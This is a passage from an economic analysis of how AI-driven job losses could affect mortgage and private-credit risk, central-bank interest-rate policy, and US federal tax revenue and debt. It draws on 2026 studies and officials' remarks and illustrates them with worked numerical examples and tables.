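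Such slumps can devastate a city without causing a national crisis, because large lenders have borrowers in many places. Chen expects AI-related mortgage trouble to appear first in technology and finance centres such as San Francisco, Seattle, Austin and New York. Whether it spread would depend on which jobs AI replaced. Car plants are concentrated in a few regions, but every city has accountants and administrators. If those workers lost income in the same years, lenders would be much less protected by having borrowers in many cities.

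### Debts that stay the same when prices fall

A mortgage contract fixes the payment in dollars. Suppose a household earns $6,000 a month, pays $2,000 on its mortgage, spends $3,000 on everything else and saves the remaining $1,000. The effect of a 10% fall in prices depends on what happens to pay:

| | Pay | Mortgage | Other spending | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | $6,000 | $2,000 | $3,000 | $1,000 |
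| Prices fall 10%, pay holds | $6,000 | $2,000 | $2,700 | $1,300 |
| Prices and pay both fall 10% | $5,400 | $2,000 | $2,700 | $700 |
| Prices fall 10%, pay falls 20% | $4,800 | $2,000 | $2,700 | $100 |

In all three cases of falling prices, each dollar of debt is worth about 11% more in goods. But the household gets into difficulty only when its pay falls too. Cheaper goods help borrowers if AI lowers production costs and wages hold up. Chen accepts that cheaper goods could offset some of the damage from lower wages, but thinks they would help less if firms kept the savings as profit, or if households spent most of their money on things AI does not make much cheaper, such as housing and health care.

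In 1933 the American economist Irving Fisher described a dangerous process he called debt deflation. Borrowers under pressure sell assets and cut spending to repay their loans. The sales push down prices, repayment shrinks the stock of deposits, and firms that earn less cut wages. The remaining debts then become harder to repay, even though borrowers have been paying them off.

Inflation currently helps borrowers. If pay keeps rising by 3% a year, as it did in the year to November 2026, a fixed mortgage payment that takes a third of a salary will take about 29% of it five years later. Debt deflation would require pay to start falling across a large part of the workforce. But someone who moves to a job at 20% less pay will find her debt harder to repay whatever happens to prices, and inflation makes this worse by raising the cost of food and fuel.

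### Private credit

Private credit funds lend to companies, so household wages affect them only indirectly. The software firms in Citrini's scenario lose revenue when their customers cut staff or build their own software, so they would struggle to repay their loans even if every laid-off worker quickly found another job.

When a company has borrowed heavily, even a small loss of revenue can leave it unable to pay its interest. Suppose a software company has revenue of $400 million and costs of $300 million, which leaves $100 million to pay interest. The private-equity firm that bought it had it take on $500 million of debt at 9%, so the company owes $45 million in interest a year. If it loses 15% of its revenue and cannot cut costs, its earnings drop to $40 million, which is not enough to cover the interest.

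Such a firm may not default for years. Some loans allow a borrower to add unpaid interest to the debt, which is called payment in kind. If a company borrows $100 million at 10% and pays nothing for three years, it will owe $133 million without having missed a required payment. According to the Federal Reserve, private-credit defaults were fairly low in the spring of 2026, but the heavy use of payment in kind suggested that some borrowers were in difficulty. The low default rate is therefore weak evidence that the loans are sound.

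Losses are also slow to appear in the funds' accounts. Nobody trades most of these loans, so funds value them with models and usually publish the results after a delay of 60 to 90 days. Chen notes that in a crisis, prices in public debt markets can fall months before the funds adjust theirs. Investors who withdraw before the adjustment gain at the expense of those who stay. Suppose a fund values its 100 shares at $1 million each, but its loans are worth only $90 million. If the owners of ten shares withdraw $10 million, the other 90 shares are worth $80 million, or about $0.89 million each instead of $0.90 million. The incentive to leave first is small here, but it grows as more investors leave.

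Private-credit funds can limit withdrawals to avoid having to sell their loans in a hurry, and several did so in 2026. 樊 reports that investors in the United States were still taking more out of these funds than they put in that autumn. A run on these funds is less dangerous than a run on a bank because they don't take deposits, but investors who can't get their money back may sell other assets instead.

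These losses could reach ordinary savers through life insurers, as Citrini warns, and the insurers' own borrowing is high by historical standards. The losses could also reach savers through banks, which lend to the funds. The Bank of England is running an exercise to find out how trouble in private markets would spread among these institutions.

Most of these weaknesses are unrelated to AI. Chen notes that the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, and the Financial Stability Board, an international group of regulators, had already warned about high debts, weak protections for lenders, opaque valuations and links to insurers. Higher interest rates or an ordinary recession could also expose these weaknesses. AI adds a reason why many software loans could go bad at the same time, even those to firms that seemed to have little in common.

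AI companies have also become large borrowers. The Bank of England cites an estimate by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, that the share of private credit going to AI investment rose from 9% in 2024 to 34% in 2025. Lenders lose money on old loans to software firms if AI replaces a lot of software, and on new loans for data centres if AI earns less than expected. A fund with both kinds of loan is partly hedged, but one that lent only to software firms at the height of their popularity is not.

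### What the financial authorities have examined

Central banks spent much of 2026 studying AI's risks to the financial system, mainly the risk that AI would disappoint investors. Bank of England staff modelled a scenario in which doubts about AI's profitability made US share prices fall by 45% over six quarters, while the extra interest that companies pay rose by 3.5 percentage points. UK output fell by 2.2% in this scenario. The staff judged that British banks could cope, because the banks had already passed harsher stress tests.

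That exercise is of little use for judging what would happen if AI worked well enough to replace large numbers of workers, because the Bank of England explicitly left the labour market out of its analysis and promised further work on it. The Bank also found that UK household debt was low by historical standards, and said only a severe shock would bring repayment burdens back near their earlier peaks. A 20% cut in professional pay would be such a shock, but the Bank has not published a test of that scenario.

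American officials have had a similar focus. In a survey for the Federal Reserve's November report, 87% of respondents named AI as an important risk to the financial system, according to Reuters' *Fed’s Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* (2026). Their concerns included cyberattacks, complicated financing and the effect of weak AI earnings on share prices. Separately, Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr said in September that AI had not yet had a material effect on the labour market but that governments and businesses should prepare for job losses, as Campbell (2026) reported in *Barr: 'now is the time' to prepare for AI-driven job losses*.

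Commercial banks seem to have regarded AI as mildly good for their business borrowers. In *Headwind or tailwind?*, a European Central Bank working paper, Buchetti, Eufinger and colleagues (2026) used banks' own estimates of how likely firms in four large euro-area economies were to default. After the release of ChatGPT, banks lowered these estimates by about 5% (from 2% to 1.9%, for example) for firms in industries highly exposed to AI. They became relatively more worried about the leading firms in each market and lent them relatively less. The changes in banks' estimates helped to predict which firms later ran into trouble.

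If a company replaces half its employees with AI, its business loan may become safer because it spends less on wages, while the employees' mortgages become riskier. The same bank may have made all these loans. Banks probably were not counting on the wage savings, though, because they lowered their risk estimates less for firms that relied heavily on labour, which had the most wages to save.

The economist Jason Furman argues in *Nervous Lenders Are Safe Lenders* (2026) that an AI bust would probably not become another 2008, because everyone is already nervous about private credit and complex financing, whereas the worst crises start with assets that people have built their plans around because they think them completely safe. His argument is reassuring about software loans and data centres, where investors are already asking for their money back, but much less so about mortgages to well-paid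 professionals, which hardly anyone is nervous about. The safety of those mortgages depends mainly on homeowners' equity, and a wave of lost salaries in the same cities would reduce that equity.

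## What central banks can and cannot offset

When people save more than firms want to invest, a central bank usually cuts interest rates so that others borrow and spend the savings. Rate cuts do much less for a borrower who has lost her salary. They reduce her mortgage payment only if she can refinance, and a lender will ask for proof of income. A central bank could therefore keep total spending steady while many displaced workers still defaulted.

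Central banks may struggle even to keep total spending steady, because a shift of income from workers to owners can raise prices at first and later leave central banks unable to cut interest rates far enough.

### How automation can cause a slump

Fornaro and Wolf divide the population into workers, who spend everything they earn, and owners, the richest tenth, who hold all the capital. Owners value wealth for its own sake as well as for what it buys, and save a larger share of their income as they get richer. Wages in dollars change slowly, so weak demand leads to unemployment.

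Suppose the central bank keeps the real interest rate fixed while AI raises J, the automated share of tasks. Workers' spending always equals their income, so the economy balances only if the owners' consumption and investment add up to the owners' income, which is J × output. At a given interest rate, this happens at only one level of income. If owners earned more, they would try to save more than firms wanted to invest, and sales would fall until their income was back at that level. Therefore

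J × output = a constant

When the owners' share of output, J, rises from 0.40 to 0.43, output has to fall by 7%. The owners' larger share makes up for the lower output, so they earn as much as before and the workers bear the whole loss. Each firm still has a reason to automate, because other firms lose most of the sales that its automation eliminates.

Their equations and parameters give these long-run results, with output before AI set at 100:

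| | Before AI | Real interest rate fixed | Full employment | Real interest rate stuck at zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 93 | 110 | 102 |
| Workers' income | 60 | 53 | 63 | 58 |
| Owners' income | 40 | 40 | 47 | 44 |
| Jobs, as % of full employment | 100 | 87 | 100 | 94 |
| Real interest rate on safe bonds | 0.5% | 0.5% | −0.4% | 0% |

The slump in the second column occurs only if the central bank leaves interest rates unchanged while 13% of workers are unemployed. No modern central bank would knowingly do that. Fornaro and Wolf use the case only as a benchmark. They don't predict a slump, and they call their parameters highly speculative.

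If the central bank instead sets interest rates to keep everyone employed, the same technology produces a boom. Firms that expect full employment also expect strong sales, so they build the equipment that AI needs. If they expect a slump, investment stays flat, even though the equipment would be just as productive, and the economy's potential output rises by less than 1% instead of 10%. Unemployment figures would understate the damage from a slump because they leave out the equipment that firms never built.

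### Why prices can rise before they fall

Fornaro and Wolf find that automation raises inflation in its early years if the central bank maintains full employment, contrary to the common assumption that AI will lower inflation by making production cheaper.

Suppose a worker earns $30 an hour and produces $50 of goods, so labour's share is 60%. AI cuts that share to 57% and initially raises hourly output by only 1%, to $50.50 at the old prices. For firms to keep employing everyone, an hour's pay can buy only 57% of $50.50, or about $28.80 of goods. Because the worker's contract still fixes pay at $30, prices have to rise by about 4%, until $30 buys what $28.80 used to buy. The extra revenue goes to the owners of machines, which are scarce because every firm wants them at once.

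Once firms have built more machines and output per hour has risen by 10%, 57% of an hour's output is worth $31.35 at the old prices. Prices can then fall by about 4% with the wage still at $30. For prices to fall at all without a wage cut, output per hour must rise by a little over 5%, which is also the growth workers need for their total income to recover.

In the simulation, automation arrives over several years. Inflation is about two percentage points above the central bank's target in the first year and later falls slightly below it. To prevent the early inflation, the central bank would have to raise interest rates and let employment drop by about 4% in the first year. This trade-off is worst when the technology replaces many workers but is barely cheaper than they are.

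Lenzu (2026) argues in *Artificial intelligence and monetary policy* that AI lowers inflation in the short run only if it raises productivity by more than it raises the cost of what firms buy. That may not happen at first, because firms spend time reorganising work and cleaning up data before they gain anything, while demand pushes up the price of chips, computing and specialised staff. People who expect AI to make them richer may also start spending more before it does.

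Lenzu adds that much of the evidence for productivity gains is based on sales revenue as the measure of output. If a firm uses AI to set higher prices or advertise better, its revenue per worker rises even though its costs haven't changed. Such gains raise profits without making anything cheaper. Early evidence suggests that firms use AI more in marketing and customer support than in production.

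### When interest rates cannot fall far enough

The second difficulty appears after the investment boom. During the boom, firms compete for savings to build machines, which raises the natural rate of interest. Afterwards, owners still receive a larger share of income and save much of it, so the natural rate falls below where it started. In the simulation, the safe real rate needed for full employment drops from 0.5% to about −0.4%.

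Fornaro and Wolf assume that the real interest rate cannot go below zero. The small remaining gap of 0.4 points eliminates most of the economy's gain from AI. Output ends up 2% above its starting level instead of 10%, and 6% of workers have no job.

That assumption is stricter than the limit most central banks face. With expected inflation of 2%, the real rate can fall to −2%, which is low enough to avoid the trap in this simulation. If labour's share fell by ten points, as in Citrini's memo, the same equations would put the natural rate at about −1.9%, almost at that limit. Output at full employment would also be about 40% higher. The model leaves out other policy tools, such as the bond purchases that central banks made after 2008.

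The US Federal Reserve raised its policy rate to between 3.75% and 4.00% in September 2026, according to the Chinese news report *库克称AI已从“降息理由”变“加息论据”* (行舟, 2026). It could therefore cut by almost four percentage points before reaching the zero lower bound.

### Paying firms to employ people

Fornaro and Wolf suggest employment subsidies because they help with both problems. The government pays part of each firm's wage bill, or cuts taxes on labour, and raises the money from owners. Hiring then costs firms less, which holds down prices, and workers receive more, which supports spending.

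In the example, a 5% subsidy would reverse the fall in labour's share. Firms would still pay 57% of output in wages, but workers would receive 60%. The difference of 3% of output would be nearly $1 trillion a year in the United States. Giving workers the same money directly would also support their spending, but it would not help contain inflation because it would not make them cheaper to employ.

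The subsidy's effect on investment depends on its timing. At full employment, better-paid workers consume more, so the central bank has to raise interest rates and firms build less equipment. In a slump, the subsidy encourages investment because firms can expect more customers. Its effect on inflation is temporary, since a constant subsidy lowers firms' costs only once.

Two assumptions make the policy look easier than it would be. The first is that owners pay a lump-sum tax, a fixed amount they cannot reduce by investing less or moving money abroad. The second is that the subsidy is too small to change which tasks firms automate. A much larger subsidy would lead firms to keep people on work that machines could do more cheaply.

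### One interest rate for two labour markets

Fornaro and Wolf model a single labour market, but AI is likely to affect accountants long before it affects plumbers, and a central bank cannot set a separate interest rate for each occupation.

*Monetary Policy in an AI-Driven Two-Speed Economy*, a Bank of Canada staff paper by Brault, Haghighi and Yang (2026), models an economy in which industries that account for 30% of spending adopt AI and the rest do not. At first, wages cannot fall, prices adjust slowly, and workers and equipment stay in their own industries. The paper compares two kinds of AI. Augmentation makes workers 3% more productive at the tasks they already do. Automation raises the share of tasks done by machines from 30% to 34%. Both would add the same amount to output if everyone stayed employed.

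Both also cause unemployment at first. With augmentation, each worker produces more, but prices adjust slowly, so customers don't buy enough extra to keep all the workers busy. The central bank can cut interest rates to raise spending, but only $3 of every extra $10 goes to the industries with unemployed workers. The other $7 goes to industries already at full capacity, where it only raises prices.

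The policy rate starts at about 4.2%, which is right for the industries without AI. Full employment in the AI-using industries needs a rate of 2.7% under augmentation and 0.8% under automation. Brault and colleagues calculate how the gap between the two rates changes when they relax their assumptions:

| Assumption | Gap under augmentation (points) | Gap under automation (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Main case | 1.48 | 3.34 |
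| Workers can change industry freely | 0.44 | 1.05 |
| Equipment can move between industries freely | 1.06 | 4.09 |
| Prices adjust at once | 0 | 5.99 |

The gap is wider under automation for two reasons. Machines take over tasks directly, so firms need fewer people even if sales hold up. Firms also all want more equipment at the same time, which drives up its price, and they pass the cost on to customers, which reduces sales. If prices adjust at once, augmented industries become cheaper and win enough customers to keep their staff, while automated industries become more expensive and lose even more staff.

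The second reason depends on a fixed supply of equipment. If firms could quickly get more computing power, its price would rise less, and automation might lower their costs from the start. The size of the gap is therefore much less certain than the ranking, which holds in every case in the table.

Helping workers change industry is the most effective remedy in the model, cutting the gap by more than two-thirds under both kinds of AI. Low interest rates could slow this movement by keeping people employed in industries that will permanently need fewer workers. But a bookkeeper cannot become an electrician in a few months, so the table's results for workers who move freely show the most that retraining could achieve.

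Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, had described the same conflict in a speech that February, *Opening Remarks for the “AI and Productivity across the Economy” Panel* (Cook, 2026). She argued that in a productivity boom "a rise in unemployment may not indicate increased slack". Slack is spare capacity that more spending could put to use. If AI has made people's skills obsolete while the rest of the economy is busy, cutting rates may produce inflation without getting those people back to work. She thought education and workforce policies might be better suited to the problem.

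Cook's argument is persuasive when displacement affects one part of a strong economy. It would not apply to the slump in Fornaro and Wolf's model. Automation causes unemployment there too, but spending is too low across the whole economy, and cheaper credit would bring jobs back.

### What AI could do to the natural rate

Central banks need to know where the natural rate is heading, because a policy rate that was right last year becomes too high if the natural rate has since fallen. Nobody can observe it directly. Lenzu starts from a standard formula:

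natural rate = impatience + sensitivity × expected growth of potential output

Impatience is the interest rate people would demand for waiting even if their incomes were not growing. The second term is there because people who expect to be richer later want to spend more now, so it takes a higher interest rate to make them save. If the sensitivity is 1 and expected growth rises from 2% to 3% a year, the natural rate rises by one percentage point.

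How long the natural rate stays higher depends on how AI affects growth. If AI makes the economy 10% larger over ten years and then has no further effect, annual growth is about one percentage point higher for a decade and the natural rate eventually returns to where it was. If AI permanently speeds up research, growth and the natural rate could both stay higher. Philip Lane, a member of the European Central Bank's executive board, draws the same distinction in *AI and monetary policy* (2026) and adds that building data centres raises the demand for savings in the meantime.

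Other forces push the natural rate down. People who fear for their jobs save more, and owners of capital save much of any income that shifts to them from workers. Lane also describes how Europe could have a lower rate than the United States. European investors would fund American and Chinese AI projects, and European firms would license the technology instead of building their own, so incomes in Europe could be high while investment there stayed weak.

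Lane and Lenzu both conclude that the net effect is uncertain. The order of events is easier to judge, because investment comes before most of the gains. In February, Cook thought that AI investment might already have pushed the natural rate above its pre-pandemic level, and that rising inequality could later reverse this. Fornaro and Wolf's model follows the same path. This sequence also means that high interest rates during the construction boom are poor evidence against a later shortage of spending.

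Lenzu compares AI to the American computer boom of the late 1990s, which raised productivity growth by about one percentage point for roughly a decade. Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, resisted calls to raise rates sharply because he believed the economy could grow faster without inflation. He was right about inflation, but share prices still crashed in 2000 and 2001. The comparison is imperfect because computers did not threaten to take over most office work.

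### What central bankers said in 2026

Before he became chair of the Federal Reserve, Kevin Warsh cited AI's expected productivity gains to argue for lower interest rates. His colleague Michael Barr doubted that greater efficiency would lower prices soon, according to GlobeSt's *Debate Over AI Growth Pits Fed Exec Against Trump's Pick for Chair* (2026). Most academic economists in a University of Chicago poll expected little effect. Almost 60% of the 45 economists thought AI would lower inflation and the natural rate of interest by less than 0.2 percentage points over two years, according to American Action Forum's *The Daily Dish*.

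By the summer, the cost of building AI had become the more immediate concern. The Next Web's *AI’s hopes and fears take over the world’s big central-bank gathering* (2026) reported that most policymakers at the European Central Bank's annual forum in Sintra agreed that cutting rates because of productivity gains that had not yet arrived would be risky. Warsh himself said inflation was still too high.

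The Federal Reserve then voted unanimously in September to raise its policy rate by a quarter of a point. Inflation on its preferred measure was 3.4% in August and had been above the 2% goal for more than five and a half years, according to Saphir (2026), in *Fed's Cook sees AI inflationary push as a top 2027 risk*. The Fed's Cook gave the most detailed account of AI's part in this. She said data centres had raised electricity and water costs by about 5%, and that companies had so far spent only a small part of the $2 trillion they had committed to AI, as 行舟 reported. Rising share prices were also encouraging people to spend. She expected AI to lower inflation modestly within a few years, a forecast also reported by Irwin (2026) in *Fed's Cook warns AI's inflationary pressure to continue in the near-term*, but not soon enough to offset the pressure on prices in late 2026.

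Warsh instead warned in San Francisco on 16 November that AI could cause widespread job losses, or a steep fall in share prices if returns disappointed investors. He did not mention inflation, though many of his colleagues had just signalled support for more rate rises, possibly as early as December, according to *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI’s potential economic impact* (Rugaber, 2026). The weak November jobs figures, published afterwards, made it harder to decide whether to raise rates.

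These events resemble the early phase of Fornaro and Wolf's model, with rising productivity, weak hiring, and prices that grow faster than pay. But the inflation Cook described comes mainly from spending on construction and equipment, while in the model it comes from machines replacing workers. Tariffs had also raised some prices. Since AI has displaced few workers so far, displacement probably explains very little of the inflation in 2026.

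### How to tell weak demand from lost jobs

If unemployment rises, a central bank has to decide whether people lack work because spending is too low or because AI has replaced them. The models and Cook's argument suggest where to look:

| Evidence | Weak demand | Structural job loss |
|---|---|---|
| Output | Falls or stagnates | Keeps growing while unemployment rises |
| Layoffs and hiring cuts | In most industries | Mainly in work that AI can do |
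| Vacancies elsewhere | Few | Many |
| Prices and pay in industries without AI | Grow slowly | Grow quickly |
| Effect of a rate cut | Mostly more jobs | Mostly higher prices |

Automation can eliminate some jobs directly and others by reducing spending. If accountants lost their jobs to automation and cut their spending, waiters could lose theirs too. A rate cut might save the waiters' jobs without bringing back the accountants', so the central bank would need to know how many people were in each group.

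Overall inflation can look normal while some industries are overheating. In the model by Brault and colleagues, augmentation lowers prices in the industries that use AI, while lower interest rates raise prices elsewhere. These effects nearly cancel out if the AI-using industries make up 70% of the economy. Separate inflation figures for each industry would reveal the overheating. Automation is easier to detect because it raises prices in both parts of the economy.

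Unemployment may also give little warning. A Federal Reserve Bank of New York survey, reported by The Next Web, found that firms were cutting back on hiring more than they were planning mass layoffs. The unemployment rate can even fall when people give up looking for work, as happened in November. Money and Banking's *Productivity and Employment* argues that unemployment and participation could respond so slowly that the Federal Reserve would have to set rates long before either showed how fast AI was changing the economy. Labour's share of income would move sooner, and by 2030 it would be several points lower under rapid AI progress than under slow progress.

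Labour's share is also an imperfect signal, because it falls when firms simply raise their prices, as they did in 2026. To tell whether AI or higher profit margins explain a fall, Lenzu recommends that central banks track firms' actual costs and individual prices. Costs per unit should fall in the industries that use AI most if it is making production cheaper, but stay the same if only margins are rising.

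Even good data would take time to interpret. John Williams, president of the New York Fed, said in May that "real-time identification of structural change is extraordinarily difficult," according to Reuters' *Fed's Williams* (2026). He expected a lasting rise in productivity growth to look temporary at first, because people are slow to change their expectations. Waiting for proof of weak demand could let a recession deepen, but cutting rates too early could add to inflation that is already above target.

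## What happens to tax revenue when wages shrink

When lower interest rates cannot keep people employed, governments usually borrow and spend more. If AI caused the job losses, the US government would have to do this while revenue from taxes on wages, its main source of income, was shrinking. The damage to its finances would depend on how much less it taxes profits than wages, and on how much AI made the economy grow.

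### How much US revenue comes from pay

Individual income taxes and payroll taxes supplied 84% of federal revenue in 2024, according to *Federal Revenue When AI Replaces Labor* (Price and Suresh, 2026), a study for the research institute RAND. Price and Suresh treat both as taxes on labour, but the income tax also falls on dividends, capital gains and the profits of many businesses. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *The future of tax policy*, put labour's contribution at about three quarters. Their breakdown explains the gap:

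- Payroll taxes raise 36% of federal revenue, all of it from pay.
- The individual income tax raises 49%, about a fifth of it from business and investment income.
- Adding 36% to four-fifths of 49% gives about 75%.

This figure is approximate. Korinek and Lockwood count retirement income with wages, although part of it is a return on savings. They also leave out all business income, even though much of what a self-employed dentist earns, for example, is pay for her own work. A later RAND brief, *If AI Takes the Jobs, Who Will Pay the Taxes?* (Wenger, 2026), uses a figure of about two-thirds.

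Most other rich countries also charge a value-added tax (VAT), a tax on consumption that firms collect at each stage of production. The United States has no federal VAT, though most states have sales taxes. In the United Kingdom, income tax and national insurance, the British payroll tax, raise 42% of tax revenue, according to Transformer's *Why we need to think about taxing AI*. The American figures leave out state and local taxes, so they are not directly comparable with the British one.

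VAT only partly protects government revenue, because owners spend less of their income than workers do. Suppose again that workers spend 80 cents of each extra dollar and owners spend 40. If $100 billion moves from workers to owners, consumption falls by $40 billion, and a 20% VAT brings in about $6.7 billion less. The government recovers some of this revenue if owners spend their savings later. Korinek and Lockwood also consider a hypothetical future in which AI systems run companies by themselves and reinvest almost everything, leaving little profit or human consumption to tax.

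### What the government loses when pay becomes profit

Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) report in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* that the top fifth of US households pay an average of 25.9% of their income in federal taxes. They assume a 15% tax rate on the capital income that AI would generate.

Suppose $100 billion moves from the salaries of well-paid professionals to the owners of AI:

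- tax before = 25.9% × $100 billion = $25.9 billion
- tax after = 15% × $100 billion = $15 billion

If capital income rises by $100 billion as wages shrink, the government loses $10.9 billion in tax revenue. Capital income would have to rise by about $173 billion to replace all the lost tax on wages.

The 15% rate combines two very different kinds of income. An investment that earns just enough to cover the cost of funding it bears a tax of roughly 10%, partly because firms can deduct the cost of new equipment quickly. Profits from existing assets, or above that minimum return, bear much more. The company pays 21%, and Dynan and colleagues estimate that shareholders pay an effective 9% on what remains, because they can delay selling their shares or leave them to their heirs:

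tax on above-normal profit = 1 − (1 − 0.21) × (1 − 0.09) ≈ 28%

They assume that AI income divides equally between the two kinds, which gives 19%, and lower this to 15% to allow for tax evasion.

The equal split greatly affects the result. If all the AI income were above-normal profit and nobody evaded tax, the government would collect slightly more than it had from the salaries. If it all came from investments that barely covered their funding costs, the government would lose nearly $16 billion for every $100 billion that moved from salaries to AI income. A few hugely profitable AI companies could therefore be better for the US Treasury than many data centres earning modest returns.

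The rate on the lost pay is uncertain too. The 25.9% is an average over everything the top fifth earn, including their capital income. Using the average for all households, 20.6%, would cut the loss to $5.6 billion. But a lawyer whose salary falls from $700,000 to $600,000 loses income on which she paid a top income tax rate of 37%.

### Why cheap AI could cost the government more

In their RAND study, Price and Suresh focus on two unknowns: whether displaced workers find new jobs, and whether AI companies charge monopoly prices or sell at cost. They simulate a hypothetical economy in which AI displaces all human labour and a transitional one in which it displaces 10% of the workforce.

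The price of AI work affects tax revenue because it determines who gets the money saved on wages. Suppose AI can do work for $10 billion that workers were paid $100 billion to do. A monopolist that charges almost as much as the workers did makes a profit of about $90 billion. At the 28% rate above, the government collects about $25 billion, nearly as much as it did from the workers. If competition drives the price down to $10 billion, there is no profit to tax. Customers gain $90 billion from lower prices, but the government does not tax that gain.

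Price and Suresh are less optimistic about the monopoly case. They find that higher corporate tax receipts would not make up for the lost taxes on pay, and that corporate tax rates would have to roughly double to match the rates on labour. Doubling the 21% corporate rate gives 42%, close to the combined income and Medicare tax rate on the top slice of a high salary, so they are probably comparing corporate tax alone with the tax on high pay. Including the tax shareholders pay narrows the gap. But companies can avoid tax by moving patents and other intellectual property to foreign subsidiaries, which Price and Suresh want the government to prevent.

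Combining Korinek and Lockwood's three quarters with the rates from Dynan and colleagues gives a rough sense of what is at stake. These are the losses of federal revenue if total output does not grow and displaced workers find no new jobs:

| | Lost pay becomes capital income taxed at 15% | Lost pay becomes lower prices |
|---|---|---|
| AI replaces 10% of pay | 3% | 7.5% |
| AI replaces all pay | 32% | 75% |

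The bottom row is unrealistic because machines that could do all human work would almost certainly raise output. The top row may be too low if the displaced workers earn more than average. Wenger reports an estimate that over the next 15 years AI could displace 10% to 15% of the hours Americans work, with the largest effect on highly paid workers such as lawyers and software developers, who pay a large share of income tax.

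The right-hand column also assumes that falling AI prices reduce total income in dollars. A central bank trying to keep inflation near its target would try to prevent this by encouraging more spending elsewhere, which would create other taxable income. Price and Suresh recommend stabilising total spending if AI causes deflation, but with caution, because doing so through the government budget would add to public debt.

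Dynan and colleagues also find that even if displaced workers eventually get jobs with similar pay, the transition would hit the budget as hard as a recession. Similar pay is an optimistic assumption. They cite research by Feigenbaum and Gross on American telephone operators, whom mechanical switching replaced in the early twentieth century. Ten years later, the former operators tended to be in lower-paid occupations or had stopped working.

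### Four scenarios for the federal debt

Dynan and colleagues reach a more cheerful conclusion about the budget, even when the gains from AI go entirely to owners. They start from the long-term projections of the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which provides Congress with budget forecasts. The CBO expects federal debt to rise from 101% of GDP in 2026 to 175% thirty years later. The three economists then add faster growth in productivity, here meaning output per unit of labour and capital combined:

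| Scenario | Extra productivity growth each year | Loss of workers | Who gets the extra income | Debt after 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBO projection | None | None | Not applicable | 175% of GDP |
| Shared growth | 0.5 points | None | Everyone, in proportion to income | 136% |
| Unequal growth | 0.5 points | None | The top fifth, through pay and capital | 126% |
| Unequal growth with job losses | 0.5 points | 2% | The top fifth, through pay and capital | 126% |
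| Owners take all the gains | 1 point | 6% | The top fifth, through capital only | 126% |
| Same growth and job losses, but pay rises too | 1 point | 6% | The top fifth, through pay and capital | 81% |

Unequal growth helps the budget more than shared growth because more of the gains go to the top fifth by income, who pay higher tax rates. The job losses in the third AI scenario don't affect the budget because the remaining workers are assumed to produce enough to keep output unchanged. If they did not, output would be lower and debt higher.

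The last two rows show how moving income to capital affects debt. GDP ends up about 35% higher in both, but debt is 49 points below the CBO projection when owners take all the gains and 94 points below when well-paid workers share them. Debt falls 45 points less in the first case because capital income is taxed lightly. The table does not support the claim in Tax Policy Center's *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here* that debt falls most when income shifts from labour to capital, since debt falls just as far under unequal growth with no job losses and only half the extra productivity growth. The Tax Policy Center is right that debt of 126% of GDP would still exceed any level in American history.

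### Why the improvement may not last

Most of the debt reduction comes from government spending growing more slowly than the economy. Of the 39 points in the shared-growth scenario, lower spending relative to GDP accounts for 30 and higher revenue relative to GDP for only 2. The remaining 7 come from the combined effect of a larger economy and higher interest rates on existing debt.

Spending lags behind GDP for several reasons. Under current law, the pensions of people who have already retired rise with prices, not wages, so they shrink relative to GDP when productivity grows faster. Higher incomes disqualify some people from Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. The projections also assume that the budgets Congress sets each year, such as those for defence and scientific research, rise only with inflation for the first decade. In the shared-growth scenario, these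 budgets fall from 6.1% of GDP in 2025 to 4.5% in 2056.

Congress could decide otherwise. Dynan and colleagues note that such spending has shown no downward trend relative to GDP for decades, and they warn that the improvement "may prove at least partly illusory". If all spending other than interest kept its projected share of GDP, only about 9 of the 39 points of improvement would remain, and debt would reach roughly 166% of GDP.

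Revenue would be an even bigger problem if owners took all the gains. Suppose federal revenue starts at 18% of GDP, GDP grows by an extra 35%, and the government collects 15% of the extra income. Revenue would then rise by 29%, while spending that kept pace with GDP would rise by 35%. The government could buy more than before, but it would have to raise taxes or borrow more for its services to keep up with the rest of the economy.

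Interest rates also matter, as the standard formula for public debt shows, with debt and the primary surplus measured relative to GDP:

debt next year = debt × (1 + interest rate) ÷ (1 + growth rate) − primary surplus

The primary surplus is revenue minus spending other than interest. If debt is 100% of GDP, the primary surplus is zero, and the interest rate and GDP growth are both 4%, debt stays at 100% of GDP. If growth rises to 4.5% and the interest rate stays at 4%, debt falls by about half a point of GDP a year. If the interest rate also rises to 4.5%, that gain disappears. The CBO expects interest rates to rise by roughly as much as productivity growth does. If they did not rise at all in the shared-growth scenario, debt would end up another 12 points of GDP lower.

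### Why the two studies reach different conclusions

Price and Suresh mainly ask what happens when people lose pay that the government already taxes, while Dynan and colleagues mostly ask who receives *additional* income. In the latter's calculation, workers who keep their jobs earn as much as before, even when owners take all the gains. It also leaves out the revenue lost when displaced workers' pay turns into capital income. Dynan and colleagues think this omission might be small because displaced workers may be mostly low-paid and therefore lightly taxed. Price and Suresh instead assume that AI replaces many highly paid professionals.

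The speed of the job losses differs just as much. If owners take all the gains, 6% of workers lose their jobs over thirty years, or about 10 million people in today's labour force. In RAND's transitional case, 10% lose their jobs, or about 17 million people, at a much earlier stage of automation. A government could borrow to cover lost revenue during a slow decline in employment while the economy grew, but a sudden decline would cut revenue before much of the growth had happened.

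Economic growth can make up for the tax revenue lost when income shifts from labour to capital. For example, if the government taxes all pay at 25.9% and all capital income at 15%, and the labour share falls from 60% to 45%, revenue per dollar of output falls by about 8%. Output then has to be about 8% higher to keep revenue steady, but 33% higher to keep total pay steady. If output grows by an amount between those two figures, federal revenue rises while workers as a group earn less.

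Growth easily exceeds this threshold in the most dramatic scenario of *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic's research institute. The labour share falls from 60% to 45% by 2030, and GDP is 32.4% higher than it would have been without AI. At the same illustrative tax rates, revenue would be about 22% higher. In *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie*, Tabarrok (2026) stresses that total labour income would be almost unchanged. But nearly one in five workers in cognitive jobs would be unemployed, and the government would have to support many of them.

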